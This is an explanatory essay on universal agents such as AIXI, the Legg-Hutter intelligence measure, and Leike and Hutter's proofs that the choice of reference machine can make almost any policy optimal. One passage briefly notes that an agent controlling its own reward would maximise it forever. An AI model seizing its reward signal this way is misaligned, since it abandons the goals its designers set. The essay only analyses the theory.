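# Is optimal behaviour a human standard? Universal agents and the rational-agent model

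## Universal agents and what "optimal" means for them

A universal agent is a mathematical model of an agent that could be placed in any environment a computer could simulate, without knowing in advance which one. The best-known model is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It combines decision theory, which picks the best action when the probabilities of its consequences are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, which supplies probabilities when the true ones are unknown. Hutter argued in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* that AIXI is the "most intelligent unbiased agent possible". In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he recommended it as a gold standard for practical programs to aim at.

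People chose every ingredient of this standard. A reasoner with no human background, such as an intelligence that evolved on another planet, might or might not choose the same ones. "Best" means much more if it would than if it wouldn't. Judging which is true requires some knowledge of how the theory works.

### The agent and its environment

In Hutter's model, an agent and an environment take turns. In each cycle the agent sends an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image or the position on a chessboard, and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history. The theory represents the environment as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next percept, given the history and the latest action.

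Legg and Hutter (2007) give an example in *Universal Intelligence* in which the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses the number of heads, 0, 1 or 2, before they settle. A correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so always guessing 1 earns 0.5 per cycle on average, while always guessing 2 earns 0.25. If the coins are heavily biased towards heads, always guessing 2 becomes the better policy, and an agent can learn this by keeping count of the results.

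The model does not specify how the agent or the environment works internally. A lookup table, a learning program and a person pressing buttons all count as policies. The reward alone defines the goal, an approach Legg and Hutter borrowed from how researchers test animals. An experimenter cannot explain a task to a dog in words, so they reward the right behaviour and the dog has to work out the task from the treats.

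A theory of the best policy needs a way to weigh early rewards against late ones. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the steady agent has 90 points and the explorer 36, but after 1,000 cycles the explorer leads by 936 to 900. A discount gives the reward in cycle $t$ a weight $\gamma_t$. The discount is usually geometric, with $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for a fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.95$ the steady agent's weighted average reward is 0.9 and the explorer's is about 0.21. The explorer does better only when $\gamma$ exceeds roughly 0.998.

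The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$ is its expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$V_\mu^\pi = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t r_t\right], \qquad \Gamma=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t .$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward in cycle $t$, and $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over all histories that $\pi$ and $\mu$ can produce together, weighted by probability.

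### Solomonoff's prior

An agent that knew its environment $\mu$ would only have to maximise $V_\mu^\pi$. The agent in this theory does not know $\mu$, and its observations never narrow the candidates down to one. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a standard intelligence-test question, "What number follows 2, 4, 6, 8?" Nearly everybody answers 10, from the rule $2k$, but the rule $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the four numbers and gives 58. People prefer $2k$ because it is simpler, which follows Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data.

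Kolmogorov complexity, after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, turns "simpler" into a number. It starts from a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can run any program. This machine is the reference machine, the description language on which the theory measures program lengths. The complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$:

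$$K(x) = \min_p\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. A long irregular string has high complexity, because any program that prints it has to contain more or less the whole string. Changing the reference machine can change a string's complexity, but only by a limited amount. Let $q$ be a program that makes some other machine $U'$ imitate $U$. Every program for $U$ then runs on $U'$ with $q$ in front of it, so moving to $U'$ adds at most the length of $q$ to the complexity of any string, however long.

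A computable environment has a program, so $K$ applies to environments as well as strings. Solomonoff's prior, in the form that Hutter uses, gives an environment $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. More generally, a universal prior is any set of positive weights $w_\nu$, one for each computable environment, that sum to at most 1. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and the sum would be infinite. The class of computable environments excludes only those that no program can describe, and Legg and Hutter defend the exclusion by arguing that a computer could in principle simulate every law of standard physics.

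The prior has a strong guarantee for pure prediction, where the agent's output doesn't affect the world. Leike and Hutter (2015) recall in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, on a computable sequence of zeros and ones, the number of wrong predictions never exceeds a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Hutter extended the prior to environments that react to the agent's actions, where a bad early action can do more harm than one wrong guess.

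### AIXI

The universal mixture $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi) is the average of all computable environments, with a universal prior as the weights:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}).$$

The left-hand side is the probability of the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. AIXI, whose name joins "AI" and "xi", is the policy that maximises value in this mixture:

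$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_\pi V_\xi^\pi .$$

The definition needs no separate rule for learning, because after a history $h$ the weight of an environment $\nu$ becomes $w_\nu\,\nu(h)/\xi(h)$. Environments that gave the actual percepts a high probability gain weight, and the weight of any environment that ruled them out falls to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* compares the agent to an ideal scientist who starts with every possible world and narrows the class as data come in. The agent must also earn rewards while it learns.

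For an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ cycles, Hutter spells out the action in cycle $k$. The recipe first gives a weight $M$ to every possible course of events:

$$M(a_{1:m}, e_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

The sum runs over every program $q$ that would output exactly the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_m$ in response to the actions $a_1,\dots,a_m$, and each program's contribution halves with every bit of its length. AIXI then takes the action $a_k$ that attains the first maximum in

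$$\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m} M(a_{1:m}, e_{1:m})\,(r_k+\dots+r_m) .$$

The last bracket holds the total reward still to come. The alternating steps at the front maximise over the agent's actions and average over percepts, which it does not control, in the order they will occur. A chess program looks ahead similarly, but it assumes the opponent will make the best reply, while AIXI averages over possible replies and looks ahead to the end of its life. No computer can carry out the calculation exactly, so AIXI is a definition of best behaviour rather than a program anyone could run.

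### A case with two environments

Each step in the sum over all environments is simple. Suppose there are only two candidate environments, both slot machines with a left and a right button. Lefty gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses left and 0 whenever it presses right. Righty does the reverse. Suppose also that the shortest program for Lefty is 2 bits long and the shortest for Righty is 4 (real programs are longer, but the arithmetic is the same). The prior weights are then $2^{-2} = 0.25$ and $2^{-4} = 0.0625$. Let the discount be geometric with $\gamma = 0.9$, which gives the first cycle a tenth of the total discount weight.

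| Policy | Value in Lefty | Value in Righty | Value in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0.2500 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Left first, switch if unpaid | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3063 |
| Right first, switch if unpaid | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2875 |

Each entry in the last column is the sum of the policy's two values, each multiplied by its weight. For "left first, switch if unpaid" it is $0.25 \times 1 + 0.0625 \times 0.9$. This is the highest total, so AIXI would follow that policy in this small world. The weights sum to less than 1, which the definition allows, and only their ratio affects the choice. The agent learns from one press which machine it has, and after that the prior no longer affects its choices. The prior's effect on the outcome is therefore a single cycle's reward.

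If the first press instead locks the agent in, it earns its first-cycle reward in every later cycle. Leike and Hutter use environments of this sort, in which the first action leads either to "heaven" (reward 1 forever) or to "hell" (reward 0 forever). Pressing left first has value 0.25 in the mixture and pressing right first has 0.0625. AIXI therefore presses left, and if the machine is Righty, AIXI never earns anything. It has still acted optimally by the theory's standard, because optimality here concerns the average over the prior and not what happens in the actual environment.

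### The Legg-Hutter measure

The average that defines AIXI also gives a score to every other policy. In Leike and Hutter's notation, the Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy is

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi = V_\xi^\pi ,$$

its value in each computable environment, averaged by a universal prior. (Legg and Hutter's original version has no explicit discount. It admits only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.) The last column of the table above is this score for a universe of two environments.

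Legg and Hutter rank a few simple agents by this measure. An agent that acts at random does badly in nearly every environment. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because it excels in only one fairly complex environment, which has a small weight, and fails to exploit even trivial regularities elsewhere. A crude learner, which tabulates the rewards that have followed each action and usually repeats what has worked best, ranks above both, and AIXI ranks highest.

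AIXI's top score follows from its definition, because a policy's score is its value in the mixture and AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest value in the mixture. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived their measure from an ordering of agents in Hutter's earlier work, which Hutter had constructed to reflect the equations for AIXI. The top score is therefore not independent evidence that AIXI is the most intelligent agent, and anyone making that claim has to justify the measure itself.

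### Where the measure came from

That case begins with about seventy informal definitions of intelligence that Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*. Of these, 18 came from dictionaries, encyclopedias and expert bodies, 35 from psychologists, and 18 from AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter themselves. They found three recurring features: intelligence is a property of an individual agent interacting with an environment, it is related to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

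Some of the seventy definitions fit the sentence better than others. *Universal Intelligence* starts from ten that Legg and Hutter consider similar in perspective, such as David Wechsler's, which refers to acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment. Others needed interpretation. Anne Anastasi tied intelligence to survival and advancement within a particular culture, and Legg and Hutter answer that a culture is part of the agent's environment. The collection also includes a definition by the AI researcher H. Nakashima in which the criteria for handling information properly do not exist beforehand and the system acquires them as it goes along, which is hard to reconcile with a reward that comes from outside in every cycle.

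Turning the sentence into a formula again required human judgement. The phrase "wide range of environments" doesn't specify how much each environment should count, so Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor to weight them. They justify this by arguing that people generally consider using the razor rational and that intelligence tests reward it. They even rank its proper use above success. In one of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. The player gets the note after each "Yes", and the questioner keeps it after each "No". By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will say "Yes" without hesitation, unaware that the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says "Yes" to that note. A player not intelligent enough to see the pattern may say "No" and live, but Legg and Hutter still count "Yes" as the intelligent answer.

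*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the measure's link between intelligence and decision-making performance across a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the motivation for the formula.

The measure is not parochial merely because humans devised it. Humans also defined prime numbers, but which numbers are prime is not a matter of human taste. The measure's origin does, however, remove one argument for its objectivity. The formula was built from expert opinion about intelligence, so its agreement with that opinion is not evidence that other kinds of reasoner would accept it. Legg and Hutter partly concede this in their collection of definitions, where they remark that it is difficult to argue that any one definition is objectively correct.

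### The claims of objectivity

Other claims are bolder. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, presents AIXI as "a universal theory without adjustable parameters" that assumes only that the environment follows a computable probability rule. Legg and Hutter list as merits of their measure that it "does not depend on any subjective criteria" and is "in no way anthropocentric". Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure non-anthropocentric in the same sentence where they trace it to a range of informal definitions.

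Ordinary intelligence tests reflect the tester's culture, since somebody has to decide how many verbal and how many visual puzzles to include. Legg and Hutter avoid this decision by using all computable environments as tests and weighting them by program length. Every general model of computation proposed so far has the same power, which suggests that computation is a basic feature of mathematics and not the product of a culture or a species.

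How far the argument reaches depends on what "objective" means. When Legg and Hutter compare tests of intelligence, they use it to mean that the result does not rest on assessments such as the opinions of human judges. The Turing test fails this criterion, and their measure meets it because it is a formula. AIXI has "no adjustable parameters" in a similarly limited sense, which is that nobody has to retune it when it moves from chess to driving. People may still have made choices beforehand in both cases. Hutter writes in 2012 that one can take any finite set of actions and percepts, "any reasonable U" and any large finite lifetime, and that this completely and uniquely defines what AIXI does, so its behaviour is unique only once those choices are made. In the 2003 account, the lifetime and the sets of actions and percepts are minor parameters. Under the heading "Unbiased", a few lines before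 claiming that their measure depends on nothing subjective, Legg and Hutter admit that changing the reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents, and that nobody has found an elegant remedy.

### Five choices and a test

An optimality criterion defines which policies count as best, or as good enough, over a class of environments. "Highest value in the universal mixture" is one example. Anyone who states a criterion for real agents has to make five choices, and for each we can ask whether a reasoner with no human background would be forced to make the same one. A proof that every alternative is inconsistent, or worse by every standard, would show that the choice is forced, but human agreement or mathematical convenience would not.

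The description language has to be chosen first, because the weights depend on it. All general computers are equally powerful, so two reasoners can simulate the same environments, but they may still disagree about which ones are simple. AIXI's optimality depends on the reference machine because the machine determines these simplicity-based weights.

A criterion also needs a goal and a discount. In AIXI both enter through the reward. Hutter includes a reward channel because humans will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". Legg and Hutter add that the universe itself contains no notion of reward for particular agents. They consider three ways to handle discounting. With a geometric discount, the agent looks only about $1/(1-\gamma)$ cycles ahead, or 20 cycles at $\gamma = 0.95$, and for every such horizon some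 task needs a longer one. With a discount of $1/t^2$, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, which appeals to them because people of age $k$ seldom seem to plan more than about $k$ years ahead. They settle on bounding the total reward, which removes the discount from the formula by moving the preference between early and late rewards into the environment's schedule of rewards.

The rule for weighing outcomes is another choice. AIXI multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results, but a more cautious reasoner could rank policies by their worst result. On the two slot machines without the lock-in, "left first, switch if unpaid" and "right first, switch if unpaid" both have a worst value of 0.9, so this reasoner would be indifferent between them, while AIXI clearly prefers one. Whether consistency alone can rule out the cautious reasoner is a question about the foundations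 of expected utility theory, which ranks options by their average value.

The fourth matter is where the agent ends and what it can compute. Hutter's formal model gives the agent and the environment each a work tape that the other cannot access, and they interact only through the tapes that carry actions and percepts. AIXI thus computes its actions as if it were outside its world, and it has unlimited time to do so. Several of the seventy definitions instead include limits on resources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, defines intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter reject such clauses as either superfluous or wrong, arguing that people would not call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller. That seems right as an account of how people use the word, but it does not settle which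 policy is best for a reasoner that uses up limited resources with every calculation.

Somebody who applies the theory to a real system has to decide how to read it as an agent. In the formulas the actions, observations and rewards are given, but a real system's signals are not labelled. A chess computer's actions are its moves if one reads it as a chess player, but it has other actions and another score if one reads it as a heater for the room it stands in. People are harder to read as agents because some rewards, such as the pain of touching a hot stove, arise inside the person. Legg and Hutter grant that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system between agent and environment. They do not move the reward inside the agent, because an agent with full control of its own reward would do best by giving itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs.

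Not every unforced choice is human-relative. A choice is human-relative if it depends on a human decision that nothing independent of humans settles. A discount of $1/t^2$ is human-relative to the extent that its appeal rests on how far ahead people plan, since a species that lived for a week, or one that never aged, would have no reason to find it natural. Other choices are agent-relative, meaning they depend on the agent's own beliefs or goals, whoever the agent is. If an agent starts out convinced that Righty is the more likely machine, its best first press is right, whether it is a human, an octopus or a computer. Neither label means "arbitrary". A choice is arbitrary when no reason favours any of the options, such as when an agent must choose between two actions with exactly the same value. Hutter suggests breaking such ties by taking the policy that comes first in alphabetical order,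 but any other rule would work as well.

A single ingredient of the theory, such as reward, can fit more than one of these descriptions. The best action is agent-relative because it depends on what earns the agent reward, and this would be true even in a universe without people. But when a particular machine earns its reward by winning at chess, that goal is human-relative, because people designed the machine that way.

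## How the choice of description language changes what is optimal

Swapping one reference machine for another changes which environments AIXI treats as likely. This does little lasting harm to a system that only makes predictions, but it can make almost any policy optimal for a system that acts.

### Prediction recovers from a bad choice

Call the program that makes one reference machine imitate another a translator. Any two machines $U$ and $U'$ have one in each direction, so the complexity of a string $x$ on the two machines differs by at most the length $c$ of the longer translator:

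$$|K_U(x) - K_{U'}(x)| \le c .$$

This is the invariance theorem.

The limit on Solomonoff's prediction errors is a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine shifts it by a bounded amount too. Leike (2016) puts the multiple at $2\ln 2$, or about 1.4, in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. If the shortest program for an infinite sequence has 500 bits on $U$, the limit is about 693 errors. If $U'$ needs a 100-bit translator to run programs for $U$, the sequence has a program of at most 600 bits on $U'$, and the limit rises to about 832. A reasoner who picked the less suitable machine may make about 139 more errors, which is a small number over a million predictions.

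In the prior, the same 100 bits can make the true rule $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times less likely, but data quickly offset this. Suppose the main rival hypothesis is that the data are fair coin tosses. It gives each observed bit a probability of one half, while the true rule gives it a probability of 1, so each bit halves the rival's weight relative to the true rule. After 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, the data have offset the whole factor of $2^{100}$.

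If the source is partly random, even a predictor who knows the true probabilities makes some errors. Solomonoff's method makes more, but the upper bound on the extra errors grows only with the square root of the number of unavoidable ones, so the extra errors become a negligible share of all predictions.

These guarantees are weak over short periods. Translators can be very long, so, as Leike points out, no guarantee for a fixed amount of data holds on every machine. In the puzzle "2, 4, 6, 8", a reasoner using a machine with the complicated polynomial built in as a one-bit instruction would predict 58. When 10 appears instead, the polynomial's weight drops to zero and the reasoner has made one wrong guess. The guarantees also apply only to an ideal predictor that no computer can run. Different computable approximations to Solomonoff's method do not always converge with one another, so two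 real programs might keep disagreeing however much data they share.

The choice of description language matters less as more data comes in, at least for the ideal predictor. Two such predictors with different languages, and so different measures of simplicity, would come to make nearly the same predictions if they observed the same long sequence.

### An agent sees only the results of what it does

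In pure prediction, the next symbol arrives whatever the guess was, so a predictor with a wrong belief keeps seeing evidence against it. But a slot machine player sees only what the pressed button paid. AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, but its estimates for actions it never takes need not improve.

Leike and Hutter show that AIXI therefore cannot have an invariance theorem. They prove this by constructing universal priors under which AIXI behaves badly. Each prior gives every computable environment a positive weight, as the definition requires, and corresponds to a legitimate universal machine.

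The indifference prior applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ cycles and, in the simplest case, two possible actions. Every program on the new machine starts with $m$ extra bits, one for each cycle. In each cycle, the machine passes the agent's action on unchanged if that cycle's bit is 0 and swaps it for the other action if the bit is 1. The rest of the program then runs as it would on the ordinary machine.

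The slot machines Lefty and Righty, whose programs had 2 and 4 bits, show the effect for a lifetime of one cycle. On the new machine, each appears once with its buttons in the normal order and once with them swapped, and every program is one bit longer. Pressing left pays in the normal Lefty, which has weight 0.125, and in the swapped Righty, which has weight 0.03125. Pressing right pays in the swapped Lefty, with weight 0.125, and in the normal Righty, with weight 0.03125. Both buttons therefore have a value of 0.15625, whereas on the old machine left was four times as good as right.

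In a longer life each cycle has its own swap bit, and all patterns of swaps are equally likely. The agent therefore can't use what a button did in one cycle to predict what the button will do in the next. Every policy has the same value, so every policy is optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the machine is a strange choice, with no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and because an agent that runs for longer than the $m$ cycles escapes the effect. Leike and Hutter also note that prediction has a similar weakness. If the shortest program for a sequence has more than $m$ bits, the error limit does not guarantee fewer than $m$ errors.

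Leike's thesis adds a construction that changes no program lengths. It targets AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that Hutter designed. AIXItl searches for proofs that candidate programs never overstate the value of their own policies, and it takes its actions only from programs that have such a proof. Leike's machine works like the ordinary one, except that in cycle $k$ it first spends $k$ steps searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard formal theory of the whole numbers. If it found one, it would output an impossibly high value. Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the two machines always give the same outputs. But Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can never rule out the impossible value, and it therefore approves no program and never acts.

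### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's other construction, the dogmatic prior, does lasting damage. It can make AIXI follow any computable policy $\pi$ chosen in advance, provided the policy is expected to earn more than a small threshold $\varepsilon$.

The construction begins with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and adds a punishing environment, $\nu_\pi$. As long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do, the punishing environment produces percepts with exactly the probabilities that $\xi$ gives them. At the agent's first departure from $\pi$, it switches to a reward of 0 forever. The dogmatic mixture combines the two:

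$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu_\pi + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

This is still a universal mixture, because every computable environment keeps a positive share of the weight it had in $\xi$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the punishing environment has weight 0.5 and the ordinary mixture 0.05. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights become $1/1.1 \approx 0.909$ and $0.1/1.1 \approx 0.091$.

While the agent follows $\pi$, it can't correct this lopsided belief through observation as it normally would, because $\nu_\pi$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions. The weights stay at 0.909 and 0.091 however many cycles pass, so the agent remains as sure of the punishment as it was at the start.

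Suppose that $\pi$ has an expected value of 1/3 and that, under the ordinary mixture, some other action would lead to the maximum reward of 1 in every later cycle. The agent then compares the following values.

| | Agent's weight | Value of obeying $\pi$ | Value of deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing environment | 0.909 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Ordinary mixture | 0.091 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.333 | 0.091 |

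No alternative can do better than the one in the table, since values never exceed 1. In general, the value of deviating is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times 0 \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1 \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

So the agent keeps a policy $\pi$ that earns 1/3, however good the alternative looks. It may abandon $\pi$ only once it expects $\pi$ to earn almost nothing.

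In his thesis, Leike changes the proof so that the mixture $\xi$ no longer has to be an environment. He pairs each environment with a second one that behaves identically while the agent obeys but punishes deviation, and he moves most of the first environment's weight to the second. The highest value of deviating is then $\varepsilon$, which is 0.1 in this example.

Leike and Hutter apply the dogmatic prior to a task in which the agent guesses the next bit of a sequence and gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. A policy $\pi$ that gets every third bit right and the others wrong has an average reward of 1/3, while guessing at random by tossing a coin averages 1/2. With the dogmatic prior for $\pi$, AIXI gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random.

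The agent can learn to predict the sequence almost perfectly, because it can infer the correct bit from each reward. It still gives the wrong answer two times out of three, expecting no reward, because it thinks that answering correctly at those points would probably make it lose all future rewards. A single correct answer out of turn would permanently dispel this false belief, because it would earn a reward that the punishing environment rules out.

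An agent that cares only about the next reward escapes this trap. In a cycle where $\pi$ requires a wrong answer, obeying earns it nothing, and the threat of losing later rewards doesn't affect it. The threat does work on an agent with a longer horizon. With geometric discounting at $\gamma = 0.95$, the value of continuing to obey is between about 0.32 and 0.35, depending on how soon the next correct answer is due, which is well above 0.091.

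The same trap exists outside guessing games. On a row of slot machines, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI playing any machine that pays something on average. It can also keep AIXI repeating any loop of states that gives it a little reward. Leike and Hutter find the same weakness in other agents that maximise expected value under a prior, if their environments can penalise a mistake for long enough.

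One exception is an agent whose prior covers only ergodic Markov decision processes, where every state remains reachable, so no mistake is permanent. If the agent's horizon also keeps growing, it eventually learns to act optimally. With a fixed horizon of, say, 20 cycles, it can still get stuck, because a punishment that lasts longer than the horizon deters it as much as a permanent one.

A comparison of program lengths shows how much more sensitive action is than prediction. By Leike and Hutter's calculation, a dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ needs a translator of only 4 bits to run ordinary programs. In pure prediction, 4 extra bits raise the limit on errors by fewer than six over an infinite sequence. In the guessing task, the same 4 bits come with a prior that holds the agent to one correct answer in three for the rest of its life. (The translator in the other direction is longer,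 because it has to contain a description of $\pi$.)

### What happens to intelligence scores

The Legg-Hutter measure uses the same kind of prior as AIXI, so the dogmatic prior affects it too. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the lowest possible intelligence when the measure uses another.

Their argument starts from the lowest-scoring policy, a version of AIXI that minimises expected reward. Its score is slightly above zero because some environments give full reward whatever the agent does. No computer can run this policy, but a finite table, which is computable, can copy its actions for the first 90 cycles. At $\gamma = 0.95$, all later cycles together carry less than a hundredth of the total discounted weight, so the table scores within 0.01 of the minimum. With a dogmatic prior for this table and a small enough threshold, AIXI follows the table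 for those 90 cycles and also scores within 0.01 of the minimum, although it still maximises expected reward under its own prior.

The same reversal can occur if AIXI stays fixed and the measure changes. In one heaven-or-hell environment, AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. If the measure gives this environment 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

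The choice of machine can also give a poor policy a high score. For every computable policy, some universal prior gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. One of Leike and Hutter's examples is the policy of doing nothing. Deep Blue is also a computable policy, so it would score almost as well as AIXI on some machines, even though Legg and Hutter place it near the bottom of their ranking.

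A stronger result holds if the agent has a finite lifetime. For every deterministic policy, some universal prior makes its actions the only optimal ones throughout that lifetime, so every such policy is an AIXI for some prior. (The indifference prior, by contrast, is a single prior that makes all policies equally good.) Knowing only that a finite-lived agent's behaviour is optimal for some universal prior therefore tells us nothing about what the agent does.

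These theorems establish only that bad machines exist. Leike and Hutter built theirs to produce these results, call them unnatural, and do not claim that a machine chosen for other reasons would behave this way. Once the examiner has fixed a machine, the Legg-Hutter measure gives definite scores. Legg and Hutter had admitted that a change of machine can reverse the ranking of two agents, but the theorems go much further. They show that the definition of a universal prior alone excludes almost no agent from the top or the bottom of the ranking.

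### Why experience does not correct the prior

A lack of exploration causes the trouble. An agent that discounts future rewards can't spend very long gathering information, because the early cycles count for too much. It has to start collecting rewards while it still knows little, when its prior largely determines what it does. If it avoids an action because of its prior, it never gets the evidence that would have changed its beliefs.

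This can happen without a rigged prior. Leike recounts a proof by Laurent Orseau that in some environments AIXI stops exploring, whatever its universal prior, because its current strategy seems good enough. If a part of the environment that the agent no longer visits later improves, the agent misses the improvement.

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops a theory of agents that learn alongside other agents, suggests Thompson sampling. An agent that uses Thompson sampling picks one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again.

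In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about one pick in eleven would come from the ordinary mixture, where the agent may well find a policy that looks better than $\pi$. The chance of picking the punishing environment 20 times in a row is $(10/11)^{20}$, or about 15%, so the agent would probably test the threat fairly soon. If the threat turned out to be empty, it would no longer deter the agent.

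If the threat were real, the same habit would ruin the agent just as quickly. The agent's own prior made this the more likely outcome, and AIXI kept obeying because the expected value of the gamble was at most 0.091, compared with 0.333 for playing safe. Thompson sampling is therefore no better at maximising value in the mixture. Anyone who recommends it for this agent is judging policies by a different standard, such as whether they eventually do well in the true environment (asymptotic optimality).

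### Is dependence on the prior a fault?

A defender of AIXI can accept all of these theorems and deny that they count against it, arguing that a prior encodes knowledge. A concept that is simple in one language may be complicated in another, so choosing a language already makes an assumption about the world. No reference machine should therefore be expected to represent perfect ignorance. Solomonoff's theory of prediction depends on the machine in the same way, and few people regard that as fatal to it.

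The agent's refusal to explore also looks sensible given its prior. Someone who is 91% sure that a mushroom is deadly doesn't eat it to find out, even if it might be delicious. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon die in a world where some actions are fatal. On this view, AIXI's caution is a strength, and the mistake is in its prior.

Finally, that belief can change, because AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of the policy that generates its data. Its owners could therefore give it a record of suitable actions and their results, instead of leaving it to discover everything for itself. The defender concludes that a general agent can't be expected to do better than this, although some machines may still be more natural starting points than others.

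The point about caution is persuasive, because any rule that forces an agent to test a threat will destroy the agent in environments where the threat is real. Someone who criticises AIXI for refusing the test is relying on knowledge AIXI does not have, namely that the threat is empty.

Supplying data is also a partial remedy. A record in which somebody departs from $\pi$ and gets a reward refutes the punishing environment at once. More generally, Leike explains that an agent of this kind learns enough to act optimally in the long run if it receives histories from a policy that explores enough. The agent can't explore for a while by itself and then switch to collecting rewards, because it can't tell when it has explored enough without knowing the true environment.

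But no finite record protects against every bad prior. Suppose the owners plan to show the agent a particular series of 1,000 actions. A policy that performs those actions and then follows $\pi$ is also computable, so it has its own dogmatic prior. An agent with that prior could watch the whole demonstration without learning that the threat is empty, because the punishment applies only to departures after cycle 1,000. The owners would need either to know something about the agent's prior, so they could choose the right demonstration, or to keep intervening.

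The claim that a prior encodes knowledge is the weakest part of the defence. The dogmatic prior assigns a high probability to a punishment for which there is no evidence, and which doesn't exist in most environments. Calling this assumption knowledge makes it sound better supported than it is. A prior encodes knowledge only if its weights have a good source, such as earlier observations, and the definition of AIXI doesn't require one.

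The defence also makes optimality much less objective. If a prior carries information about the world, then AIXI is a family of agents with different information, and "optimal" means optimal under one member's prior. That is a reasonable notion of rational choice under uncertainty, but it is much weaker than Hutter's 2000 description of an unbiased agent. Leike quotes a later statement by Hutter, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", and argues that the new results seriously challenge it. He concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence until somebody finds new arguments for its optimality. Hutter co-wrote the 2015 paper, which reaches nearly the same conclusion but still allows that AIXI may serve as a gold standard for AI.

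### Subjective for whom?

Leike and Hutter call Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective". In his thesis, Leike calls a criterion of optimality objective if it doesn't depend on a prior over environments, so "subjective" here means that the result changes with the prior. Human beings don't appear in the proofs, which would hold equally for an AIXI that an alien civilisation built on its own preferred machine.

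The optimal policy for an agent that acts on its own prior depends on the description language that sets the prior's weights. Once those weights are fixed, finding the policy that maximises value is a mathematical problem, and a human and an alien who calculated correctly would reach the same answer. They would also agree that an agent with different weights should act differently.

Solomonoff (2009) understood subjectivity in much this way, as the information from personal experience that a statistician has to put into the system. He considered it a desirable feature of his theory rather than a "bug". A doctor who has seen thousands of patients should start from different probabilities than a student, and neither set of probabilities is arbitrary.

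AIXI fits this picture less well because its prior is in place before its first percept, so any experience the prior reflects must be someone else's. An animal's initial expectations could reflect its ancestors' experience over many generations, while an artificial agent's come from its designers. If the designers chose the reference machine because its instructions seemed simple to them, the prior is agent-relative in how it works but human-relative in its origin, much like the goal of a machine that people built to win at chess.

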